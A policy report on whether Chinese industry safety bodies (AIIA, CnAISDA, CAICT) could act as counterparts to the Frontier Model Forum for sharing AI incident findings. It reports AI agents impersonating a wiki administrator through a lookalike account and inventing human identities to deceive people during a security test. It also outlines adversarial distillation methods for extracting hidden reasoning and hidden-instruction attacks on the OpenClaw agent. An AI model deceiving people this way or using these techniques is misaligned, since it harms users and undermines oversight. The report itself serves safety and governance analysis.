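# Chinese AI industry safety bodies as possible counterparts to the Frontier Model Forum

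## What the Frontier Model Forum does and what a counterpart would need

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is an American non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tell one another, in confidence, about dangerous flaws and abilities in their AI models. The industry calls the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day "frontier" models. Chinese companies build models that compete with the American ones, but none belongs to the Forum, and China has no body that does quite the same job.

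Three Chinese arrangements partly resemble the Frontier Model Forum. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry group with ties to a state research institute, issued safety commitments in December 2024. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions, has represented China in AI safety discussions abroad since February 2025. Some Chinese companies have also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Whether any of these could exchange safety findings with Western companies or governments depends partly on what such an exchange involves, and the Forum is a working example of one.

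### Incident findings

An incident finding is what a developer learns from a dangerous or unexpected event involving its model, or from a test that reveals a dangerous capability or flaw. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes two such events involving AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks together. They made some of their edits from an account whose name differed from an administrator's by a single Cyrillic letter. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. In the other, agents made up human identities and used them to deceive people during a security test at the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

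A test can also produce a finding when nothing goes wrong. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that Anthropic's model Mythos was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a benchmark that measures how well an agent finds and exploits software weaknesses without help. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) presented the result as a measurement of ability, but other developers and network defenders would still want to know about it early.

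In an issue brief of May 2026, the Forum distinguished three activities: sharing safety knowledge, which is continual and voluntary; reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority once an event crosses a set threshold; and responding, which is the emergency work of containing the event. In the wiki case, notifying a regulator would be reporting, and shutting the agents down would be responding. The knowledge to share would be that agents may use a public website as a shared notebook and pass themselves off as the person who runs it. Another developer could check its own agents for this behavior within days. The Forum also pointed out that near misses often fall below any reporting threshold but still carry a warning, so voluntary exchange suits them better.

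*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) makes the general case for sharing findings. A developer that learns of a new capability or risk can prepare for emergencies it has not yet faced and revise its safety framework, the published document in which it explains what it tests for and what it does when a model becomes too dangerous. The paper does not discuss sharing across borders.

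Extending it to a rival country takes some inference, but the evidence supports doing so. Meserole recalled that in early 2025 a group of researchers forecast that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. By early 2026 the leading models of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reached around 80%. Companies that use similar methods seem to reach similar abilities at about the same time, so whatever one encounters first, the others will probably encounter soon. Chinese developers belong to that group. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* cites a late 2025 Stanford University report that found Chinese models level with or even ahead of their foreign counterparts. The harm can also cross borders, as it did with the American agents and the German-language wiki.

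Some findings, such as a badly configured server at one company, reveal little about other companies' models. Other findings could help attackers. An attacker could use a full description of a jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) as instructions. This is the main reason developers share such findings in confidence, and why the choice of recipient matters so much.

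### The Forum as an organisation

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. Earlier that month, the White House had announced a voluntary agreement on AI guardrails with the same four companies and with Meta, Amazon and the startup Inflection (Fortune, 2023). Fortune also raised a concern that applies to most trade associations, that rivals who organise together may gain undue influence over their industry's rules.

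The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax status for business associations, but it says on its *Our mission* page that it does not lobby. It does respond to government consultations. Its *Publications* page lists five sets of comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026, along with Meserole's testimony.

Members fund the Forum through fees and have representatives on its operating board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists mostly policy executives on the board, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The report gives no headcount, but that budget cannot pay for a large staff, so members' own employees must do much of the technical work. The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund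 set up by its founders and several philanthropies, which had awarded more than $9 million in grants by the end of 2025.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. A new member must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The safety record means documentation, review processes and research, and in its 2024 page *Membership*, the Forum also wanted firms to publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models.

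None of the three criteria concerns a company's nationality. The Forum's definition of a frontier model is also fairly generous. For membership purposes, a model counts if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A developer whose best model trails the leaders by less than a year could therefore qualify, and if the Stanford assessment is right, some Chinese developers would. The Forum has more discretion in judging a developer's safety record, so it could more easily refuse an applicant on that ground.

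### The information-sharing agreement of March 2025

The founders gave the Forum a mandate to build secure ways of sharing information about AI risks, but the companies took twenty months to agree on terms. In the meantime, the Forum tested sharing with material that was close to publication. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people who misuse its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. It also spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the companies could safely exchange. All the members then signed an agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

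A member that wants to share something must first be able to place it in one of three categories.

- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its behaviour. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- *Threats* are attempts to break into a frontier model or manipulate it. A member may pass on who seems to be behind an attempt, what route they took and what technical traces they left.
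- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could help to cause harm on a large scale. The Forum's examples are help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's capacity to act autonomously.

Most incident findings would fit this scheme. The CyBench result is a capability of concern. The wiki case probably is too, as an instance of model autonomy, although the Forum has not said how it would classify it. Ordinary product failures, biased outputs and privacy complaints fall outside the scheme. The Forum kept the scope narrow because it expects a short list of serious risks to bring the right technical teams together and spare them many minor notices.

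Only member firms may receive the material, and sharing is voluntary. The agreement does not replace any legal duty to inform a government. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

The Forum also limits how recipients may use shared information. Its published list of nine permitted uses covers only safety and security. A company may use what it receives to improve its detection of attacks, build tests for dangerous capabilities, strengthen its own safeguards or plan for incidents. It may also generate training data from it, but only to close a known safety gap. Using a rival's test result to make a product more competitive would fall outside the list. Enforcing such limits depends on the sender's ability to notice a breach and respond, which matters for any exchange with a foreign partner. Six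 companies that operate under the same courts and meet regularly are in a decent position to do that, but an American company and a Chinese one would not be.

The Forum has said more about the aims of its confidentiality arrangements than about how they work. It has built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure so that members can speak candidly, keep their intellectual property and stay within antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell one another. Its announcements do not explain how members share material, who at each company may see it, or what happens after a leak. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, found the details of implementation and use unclear. One clue to how members sort sensitive material is a brief from the same month as the agreement, in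 which the Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: some for the general public, some for trusted expert networks only, and some that a company should keep private.

More than a year after the signing, six American companies with large legal departments were still unsure what they could legally share with each other. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government might become public. An exchange with China would raise these questions under Chinese law as well as American law.

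### What members have shared, and who else may join

The Forum published its first account of results from its information-sharing, a *Progress Update*, on 16 February 2026. It reported that members had used the agreement to share information including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks, and improved safety protocols. The Forum said it had also used this information to write guidance and assemble test datasets for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask.

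This is good evidence that companies share material through the channel, but weaker evidence of how much. The Forum did not publish a count of items, name any incident, or say which companies sent material and which mostly received it. The claim that sharing has made models safer comes from the Forum alone. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable in a confidential arrangement, but anyone who wants to copy the arrangement has to take its effectiveness partly on trust.

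In the same update the Forum announced that it would pilot voluntary sharing with outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies". It also wanted to build further channels with governments and to share tools too sensitive to publish. In May 2026 it repeated the aim of widening the arrangement. The Forum has not announced any new members since the update. Meserole still counted six members in June, and in September the latest membership item in the Forum's news list was Amazon and Meta joining more than two years earlier. The Forum has not named any company in the pilot or announced that it has approached a Chinese one. It may have approached one privately, and the pilot may not have started.

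Some of the Forum's work is open to anyone. By 10 November 2026 it had released *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a method for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. An assessor scores each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a tier. Without a common scale, two organisations can disagree about whether the same jailbreak is urgent. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 from outside experts and organisations, with no condition about where they come from. A Chinese laboratory could adopt the scale without joining any organisation or receiving confidential documents, and an American company could then more easily interpret any finding the laboratory chose to share.

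In September 2026 The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The new authority would set standards for testing models before release, certifying auditors and reporting safety incidents. If it is created, a Chinese body that wants to compare notes on incidents might have to deal with two American organisations, the Forum for confidential findings and the new authority for the rules on reporting them.

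### Distillation and the Chinese developers

Distillation changed the Forum's relation to Chinese companies in the spring of 2026. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, a developer does it on a large scale with another company's model, against that company's terms of service.

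In a February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, the Forum explained how adversarial distillation works. The most valuable material is the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Companies usually hide this from users, so the copier writes prompts that get the teacher to reveal it, or submits its own reasoning and asks the teacher to correct it. The copier can also have the teacher grade answers and explain its grading in full. It collects many such exchanges and trains the student on them. Honest customers can make the same requests, which makes the practice hard to detect.

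The safety argument is that the student acquires the teacher's abilities but may not acquire its safeguards. A model with strong coding skills and little safety training would help hackers, especially if its developer releases it openly. This argument is sound, but the American companies clearly have a commercial interest too. City AM described them as protecting their pricing power against cheaper Chinese rivals, and The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites an estimate by US authorities that the practice costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year.

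The Forum named no country or company in its February brief. On 6 April, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts by Chinese competitors. It attributed this to people familiar with the matter. Two days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, treated the plan as a public announcement by the companies in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). It is safer to rely on Bloomberg's account of its own sourcing.

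FDD reports that OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying from ChatGPT soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It adds that in February 2026, OpenAI repeated the accusation to a congressional committee and Anthropic made similar accusations against three Chinese companies. In June, Meserole told Congress that "foreign rivals" could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that state-linked attackers could then use that AI against the United States. He mentioned the accusation against DeepSeek in a footnote.

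This makes the Forum an awkward partner for a Chinese developer. If DeepSeek joined, three of its fellow members would be sharing information on how to catch it. They could hardly give their detection methods to a company they suspect, and DeepSeek would have reason to wonder what else they were saying about it. The problem is smaller for a Chinese developer that nobody has accused, but the reported effort is aimed at Chinese competitors in general, and American security teams would probably be cautious with any of them. A Chinese developer therefore seems unlikely to be among the first outsiders in the Forum's pilot.

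Pressure from Washington may reinforce this. FDD wants the US government to play a larger role in the sharing, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, also argues that the industry's own defences are not enough. If the Forum's channel serves American policy towards China more closely, a Chinese company would be less able to treat it as neutral.

This does not apply to every kind of finding. For example, a warning that a certain kind of agent tends to impersonate people reveals nothing about how Anthropic detects suspicious customers. The companies could, in principle, discuss dangerous capabilities with a Chinese counterpart without discussing distillation. They would probably need a separate agreement, because every signatory to the current one may also receive threat information.

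### Industry bodies and ministries

A Chinese counterpart would also differ from the Forum in whom it answers to. Like most Western trade bodies, the Forum takes its money and instructions from its member companies. Chinese industry alliances tend to work under the guidance of a ministry, and a state research institute often does their day-to-day work. The AIIA has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A body close to a ministry can more easily persuade companies to take part, and it knows what the government will tolerate. But these ties also make it harder to separate sharing information with other companies from reporting it to the government. The Forum has warned that companies hold back if taking part in an exchange might trigger a duty to report to a regulator,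 and a company that tells a ministry's own institute about a dangerous flaw may feel that it has told the ministry. The difference is one of degree, since several American developers have voluntary channels to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Forum was a founding member of a consortium that CAISI's predecessor organised. But an American company can still share a finding with the Forum without sharing it with the government.

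### Five questions for any counterpart

The Forum's history suggests five questions to put to a Chinese body, or to any other organisation that might take part in an exchange.

1. Which developers belong to it? Findings about a frontier model come mainly from the company that trains it. A body without those companies can pass on only what they choose to tell it, and a body with only some of them will miss what happens at the rest.

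2. Does its task include incident findings? A promise to test models carefully is not a promise to tell anyone the results. Even the Forum, whose founders had information-sharing in mind from the start, needed a separate agreement before its members exchanged anything sensitive on a regular basis.

3. Can it hold confidential material? This calls for a secure means of transfer, terms that bind the recipients, and a clear answer about whether officials can read what the companies send. A body that mainly publishes reports or holds conferences may have none of these.

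4. Can it release material abroad on its own authority? The Forum's members have so far limited their agreement to themselves, and they could change that by their own decision, within the limits of American law. A body that must first ask a ministry may still be able to take part, but a warning about a jailbreak already in circulation loses much of its value while it waits for approval.

5. Is a foreign body willing and legally able to receive it? Willingness depends on whether the recipient believes the finding and trusts the sender's motives, which the distillation dispute has made harder on both sides. The legal part can fail even where the will exists. An American company that receives a Chinese finding will usually want to ask something back, and its reply may count as an export of technology.

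## The AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments of 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, endorsed six safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, rates this as the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety until then. The AIIA has the right members for a counterpart to the Frontier Model Forum, but the commitments mostly concern testing and securing the companies' own models and include very little on sharing findings between companies.

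### CAICT and the ministry behind the alliance

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the AIIA as a prominent industry consortium under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT, the ministry's research institute, is the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general. CAICT mentioned both roles in July 2025 when it published CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, which builds on the 2024 commitments.

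CAICT also drafted the 2024 commitments and released them through the AIIA, according to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance. A member that reported a dangerous flaw to the AIIA would therefore, in practice, be reporting it to CAICT.

CAICT runs the alliance, tests models and helps write China's technical standards, and sometimes the same people do several of these jobs. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists Wei Kai of CAICT as a vice-chair of the AI safety working group at TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety. Wei also helped write the AIIA's 2026 guide to the security of AI agents. This overlap is useful because CAICT could turn a company's finding into a new test or draft standard fairly quickly. But it also means a company cannot easily tell the alliance something without telling people who shape the rules it must follow.

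In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and produced a self-discipline pledge for the industry. Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. The 2024 commitments contain no penalties, and Concordia AI points out that nobody can enforce them. But a company that expects them to lead to regulation too has some reason to take them seriously and to be careful about what it volunteers.

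### What the companies promised

The full text is short. In English translation, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) set out these duties:

1. *Safety teams and risk management.* Each company names a person responsible for safety, sets up a specialised team and manages risk from development through to deployment. It sets its own "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes suitable precautions when it releases a model openly. The text gives no example of a danger serious enough to stop a release.

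2. *Testing.* Specialists attack the model as an adversary would, a practice called red-teaming, before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the priority is how safely and reliably they understand, reason and make decisions, including in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitment does not mention weapons or hacking, and it does not say who should see the results.

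3. *Data security.* The company watches for data poisoning and deals with it promptly. It also encrypts operational data, controls who can reach it and prevents its models from leaking private information.

4. *Infrastructure security.* The company monitors the software and hardware on which its AI systems run and regularly tries to break into them. It promises to "identify and report security vulnerabilities in the infrastructure" and to assess the risks they pose. It also prepares emergency procedures, assigns responsibility and makes improvements after an incident.

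5. *Transparency.* The company discloses its safety measures and explains what its model can do, where it is suitable and where it falls short. It warns the public of potential risks in model documentation, service agreements or similar texts.

6. *Frontier research.* The company studies the risks of new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in embodied AI, which means AI that controls a physical body such as a robot. It shares its research findings with the public.

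The promise to report vulnerabilities comes closest to a duty to share an incident finding, but it does not name a recipient. The recipient could be the company's own management, the owner of the affected system, or the ministry. The Chinese wording of the same clause in the July 2025 text does not specify one either. The clause comes between testing the infrastructure and assessing the risk, so it seems most natural to read it as an internal report to whoever must fix the problem. The clause also concerns infrastructure, so a weak password on a training server would clearly count, while a jailbreak that works on the model probably would not.

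When the commitments name an audience outside the company, it is the public or "all stakeholders", so a rival developer would learn what everyone else learns, and at the same time. Public disclosure works for a model's general limitations and for research that is safe to publish, but it works badly for a jailbreak that still succeeds, which is the kind of material the Forum's members share in confidence.

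Suppose a signatory's agents began to impersonate the administrator of a public website, as OpenAI's agents did on the German-language wiki. The company should already have a team and a procedure for such an event, and it might later publish research on the behaviour. But the commitments would not oblige it to warn Alibaba, the AIIA or OpenAI, and it would probably not be in breach if it kept quiet for months.

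A signatory could warn a competitor or a foreign laboratory about a dangerous ability and still honour all six commitments. However, the signatories have no agreed way to give such a warning and no terms that would protect them if they did. They also lack a common threshold. Each company sets its own risk baseline, so two of them could observe the same dangerous ability and disagree about whether it deserved a warning. Singer found the language close to that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, though the Seoul commitments put more weight on red lines for severe risks.

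### Who signed, and who did not

The English translation uses registered company names, and some of these hide well-known developers. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax and "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI. Under their familiar names, the first 17 signatories were:

- the large technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, together with Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance
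- the model developers 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which now also calls itself Z.ai
- the older AI and security firms 360, 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- the telecoms operator China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

This group is much broader than the Forum's six members. Megvii and SenseTime became known for image recognition, and 360 is mainly a security company. Breadth helps when a finding concerns a tool that everyone uses, but it makes confidentiality harder because many more people would see a detailed description of a jailbreak.

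The most obvious absence among the first signatories was Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Singer named it and DeepSeek as startups whose reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1 at the time of the signing. StepFun, another model developer, was also missing. In its January 2026 report, CAICT counted 22 signatories, five more than at the start, but did not name the new ones, so Moonshot may be among them. StepFun has since worked with the alliance as a co-author of the 2026 agent guide, so a company can evidently take part in the AIIA's safety work without having been an original signatory.

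### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

CAICT followed up within weeks. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the signatories to send details by 15 March 2025 of how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. It pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples to follow and encouraged companies to share their methods of evaluating risk. CAICT planned to compile the best practices into a guide for the industry.

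The results appeared in July 2025, when 18 companies disclosed 43 practices on a public CAICT website. Only 17 companies had signed at first, so at least one of the 18 joined later. CAICT reports that the entries cover all six commitments and include topics such as the organisation of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

That is more follow-up than many voluntary pledges get. It also shows that CAICT can get most of a large group of competing companies to share information about their safety work, which any future exchange of findings would need. But 43 practices from 18 companies is an average of fewer than two and a half each, for six commitments. The companies could also choose what to present, and they had an incentive to choose what reflected well on them. CAICT seems aware of the problem, since it suggests in the same report that the industry use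 sandbox trials and third parties in future to check that the disclosures are true and the measures work.

The disclosures also cover methods rather than events. A competitor could learn something useful about management from how a company organises its red team, but would not learn which attacks had recently succeeded. Although CAICT lists emergency response mechanisms among the disclosed practices, its account of the exercise gives no example of a company using one in an emergency.

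### The follow-up text and the dispute over DeepSeek

Yu Xiaohui presented the new framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank. It has seven commitments, up from six, and commentators disagree about what kind of document it is.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, AI Frontiers, 2025) called the framework a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". That would suggest that China's best-known model developer had backed away from a promise it made seven months earlier. On the opposing reading, the framework was only the alliance's plan for its next steps. Nobody had yet been asked to sign it, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the original commitments.

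The Chinese text is a set of commitments, not a work plan. In it, "we" promise to do seven things, most of them in the same words as in 2024. AI Frontiers was right to that extent, but the text has no list of signatories, so DeepSeek could not have been missing from one. The opening paragraph presents the text as an initiative by members of CnAISDA, with CAICT in the lead. CnAISDA's founding members were universities, laboratories and think tanks, and included no commercial AI company.

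CAICT said it would put the framework into practice with "the signatory companies" through disclosures and testing. It most likely meant the companies that had signed the AIIA's commitments, including DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have stayed away from the launch or otherwise declined to lend its name, but AI Frontiers does not give the basis for its claim. For the July disclosures, CAICT's report gives the number of companies but not their names, so it cannot confirm that DeepSeek took part. This evidence is too weak to treat the 2025 text as a sign that DeepSeek withdrew.

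The framework lists things AI companies should do, such as testing their models before release, but research institutions launched it and no company is on record as having signed it. Its new promises are therefore weaker evidence than the 2024 commitments of what DeepSeek or Alibaba will do.

The seventh commitment, which is new, is to take part in global dialogue on AI safety and to contribute to "the exchange of experiences and best practices in risk identification, assessment, and mitigation". The Chinese version uses the verb "share". No other passage in either set of commitments comes as close to committing a company to tell foreign counterparts what it has learned. A developer could cite it to justify sending a warning abroad. But experiences and best practices are general lessons, and a company could fulfil the commitment by giving a talk at a conference.

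The sixth commitment also changed, and now calls for closer study of how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and high-risk settings. This brings it nearer to the Forum's concern with weapons and hacking. The new version omits the sentence about uncontrollable elements in agents. CAICT did not explain the cut, but the alliance was still interested in agents the following year.

### Agents and OpenClaw

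In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on AI agent safety, again led by the AIIA. Concordia AI reports the number of companies but not their names or the terms, so it is unclear whether they promised to tell one another about incidents.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that anyone can install on their own computer, provided a practical test almost at once. It connects a language model to messaging services such as WeChat and lets the model run commands, open files and control a web browser. It spread rapidly through China in early 2026 under the nickname "lobster", and Chinese cloud companies began offering one-click installation. An attacker could make the agent leak its owner's data by hiding instructions in a web page. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) also reports that many installations were directly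 exposed to the public internet.

This is close to an ideal case for an exchange among companies, because many of the alliance's members offered the same software and a flaw that one found would also affect the others' customers.

The government acted before the alliance did. On 5 February, MIIT's vulnerability database warned of relatively high security risks in certain versions of OpenClaw, and on 11 March it published a list of dos and don'ts. The alliance sent its own notice to members the next day, five weeks after the ministry's first warning. Later in March, the national emergency response centre for computer networks and a cybersecurity association jointly issued guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers.

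The AIIA's notice contains the alliance's clearest promise to share information. *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reported that the alliance undertook to track security risks in OpenClaw and similar agents and to pass risk warnings and security practices on to its members. It also planned technical exchanges and training, at which experts would describe how they protect their systems. The alliance would share the warnings "where conditions permit", in Coinlive's translation, but it did not say what those conditions were. They might concern confidentiality, official approval or whether it had anything to pass on.

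The AIIA has a channel for sending warnings to its members and has said it will use it. In the known cases, though, the information came from the authorities or the alliance's own staff. An exchange like the Forum's would also need companies that are willing to share what they find with their competitors.

Concordia AI reports that the alliance focused on cloud providers, collecting their best practices and running security tests on them. For AIIA (2026), a guide to deploying OpenClaw and similar agents safely, the alliance's safety committee then drew on the experience of eight organisations: CAICT, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, MiniMax, StepFun, Tencent's cloud business and Zhipu AI. Competitors sat on the same drafting committee and agreed on what goes wrong with agents and how to prevent it.

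The guide advises companies to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs, require human approval before it moves money or deletes important files, and keep key logs for at least six months. It also warns that an attacker who takes over one agent may use it to reach others that trust it. The guide describes these dangers in general terms, without recounting any incident at a named company. Its three references are two official warnings and the alliance's own notice.

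Under the alliance's guide, a provider that discovers a vulnerability should promptly report it to CAIVD, MIIT's database for flaws in AI products, and tell its users about the flaw and the progress of the repair. The guide does not mention telling other providers. If Tencent found a flaw in the way its cloud service ran OpenClaw, it would tell the ministry and its customers under this procedure. Baidu would learn of the flaw only if the ministry passed it on, Tencent chose to tell it, or somebody published it.

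When a flaw is in open-source software, publishing it can be enough to reach the people who need to know. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University published a vulnerability in OpenClaw together with a patch. Anyone running the software, in China or abroad, could use the patch without belonging to any alliance. CAICT helped circulate this finding, but a university team with no tie to industry could have done the same.

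### Whether members exchange findings

In January 2026, more than a year after the companies signed the commitments, CAICT reported that the industry had not yet established a mechanism for sharing information about vulnerabilities, typical cases and defences. According to CAICT, this information remains scattered among companies, and most of them cannot draw on others' experience when they have problems. CAICT adds that the industry has no common procedure for reporting, assessing and repairing risks, and that some risks keep spreading as a result.

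This admission is strong evidence, because CAICT runs the alliance and would have good reason to advertise an exchange if one existed. It predates the OpenClaw notice, so sharing may have improved a little since. Some companies may also trade warnings privately, as security engineers often do. But neither the notice nor the guide describes a standing channel for members to share findings with one another.

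CAICT's report cites the Frontier Model Forum as an example of industry cooperation, and describes how the Forum's members worked out a process for disclosing vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities and shared cases from their red-teaming. It then presents CAICT's own project, a specialised database of AI vulnerabilities. Security companies and independent "white hat" hackers would submit flaws under set rules, and CAICT would assess the value of each submission. This database is probably CAIVD or part of it, though the report does not use that name.

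The database would do part of the Forum's job by collecting flaws from many sources in one place. Because outsiders can contribute, it might include flaws that the developers have missed or would rather not disclose. But the Forum's members send findings to one another, while contributors to the database send them to an institute of the ministry, which also receives the vulnerability reports that Chinese law requires. CAICT describes how people submit flaws but says little about what developers get back. A vulnerability database is also better suited to software bugs than to findings that a model has become much better at hacking or has started to deceive its testers.

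CAICT relies on its own tests for such findings. In November 2025 it published an assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the results. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When asked to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, the models refused only 53.7% of the time. CAICT rated two of the models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

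In the Forum's terms these are capabilities of concern, and CAICT published its findings on them for anyone to read, including security teams in the United States. But the models were open, so CAICT could test them without any company sharing confidential information. CAICT also tends to publish results without saying which model got which score, which spares the developers embarrassment but makes the findings less useful to anyone deciding which model to worry about.

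In February 2026, CAICT extended its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas. If CAICT tests the rest, it will have its own findings on the most serious risks, which it could share without asking any company to reveal secrets.

CAICT already has foreign partners. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reported that CAICT launched an initiative on the safety of open-source models with Ant Group, a United Nations agency and the British Standards Institution. Working with a standards body on a public document is much easier than handling a confidential warning, but it means a Western organisation with a finding to share would know whom to contact. That organisation would have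 to assume that anything it told CAICT could also reach the ministry, and it could not count on the finding reaching DeepSeek or Alibaba. Neither problem matters much if the warning is safe to publish, but anyone sending a working jailbreak would want written terms on who may see it, and the AIIA has not published any.

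## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) links eight Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks, including CAICT. It represents China in discussions with AI safety institutes abroad, which are government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks. No commercial AI company took part in founding CnAISDA. The companies that produce most incident findings belong to the AIIA, which works mainly inside China.

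### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain controversially invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce their own safety institutes.

Several Chinese scientists and policy advisers wanted an institute too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces their efforts through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. In June 2024, Chinese panellists at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) publicly welcomed the idea. In July, the Communist Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not specify which risks it meant.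 Competing groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward, and some websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. That September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

The US Commerce Department first convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China was not a member. DigiChina could not establish why. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, China may have been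 too slow to create an institute, or its officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing one and then not being invited.

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that the chair, Xue Lan, introduced it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. More than 60 experts took part. The Institute lists the Frontier Model Forum among the participating organisations, so the Forum has had at least one contact with CnAISDA, though at a public event that was broadcast live.

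### Founders and leading figures

The eight founding institutions are:

- Tsinghua University, which provides CnAISDA's address and telephone number
- Peking University
- BAAI, a research institute that also brings together much of the capital's AI community
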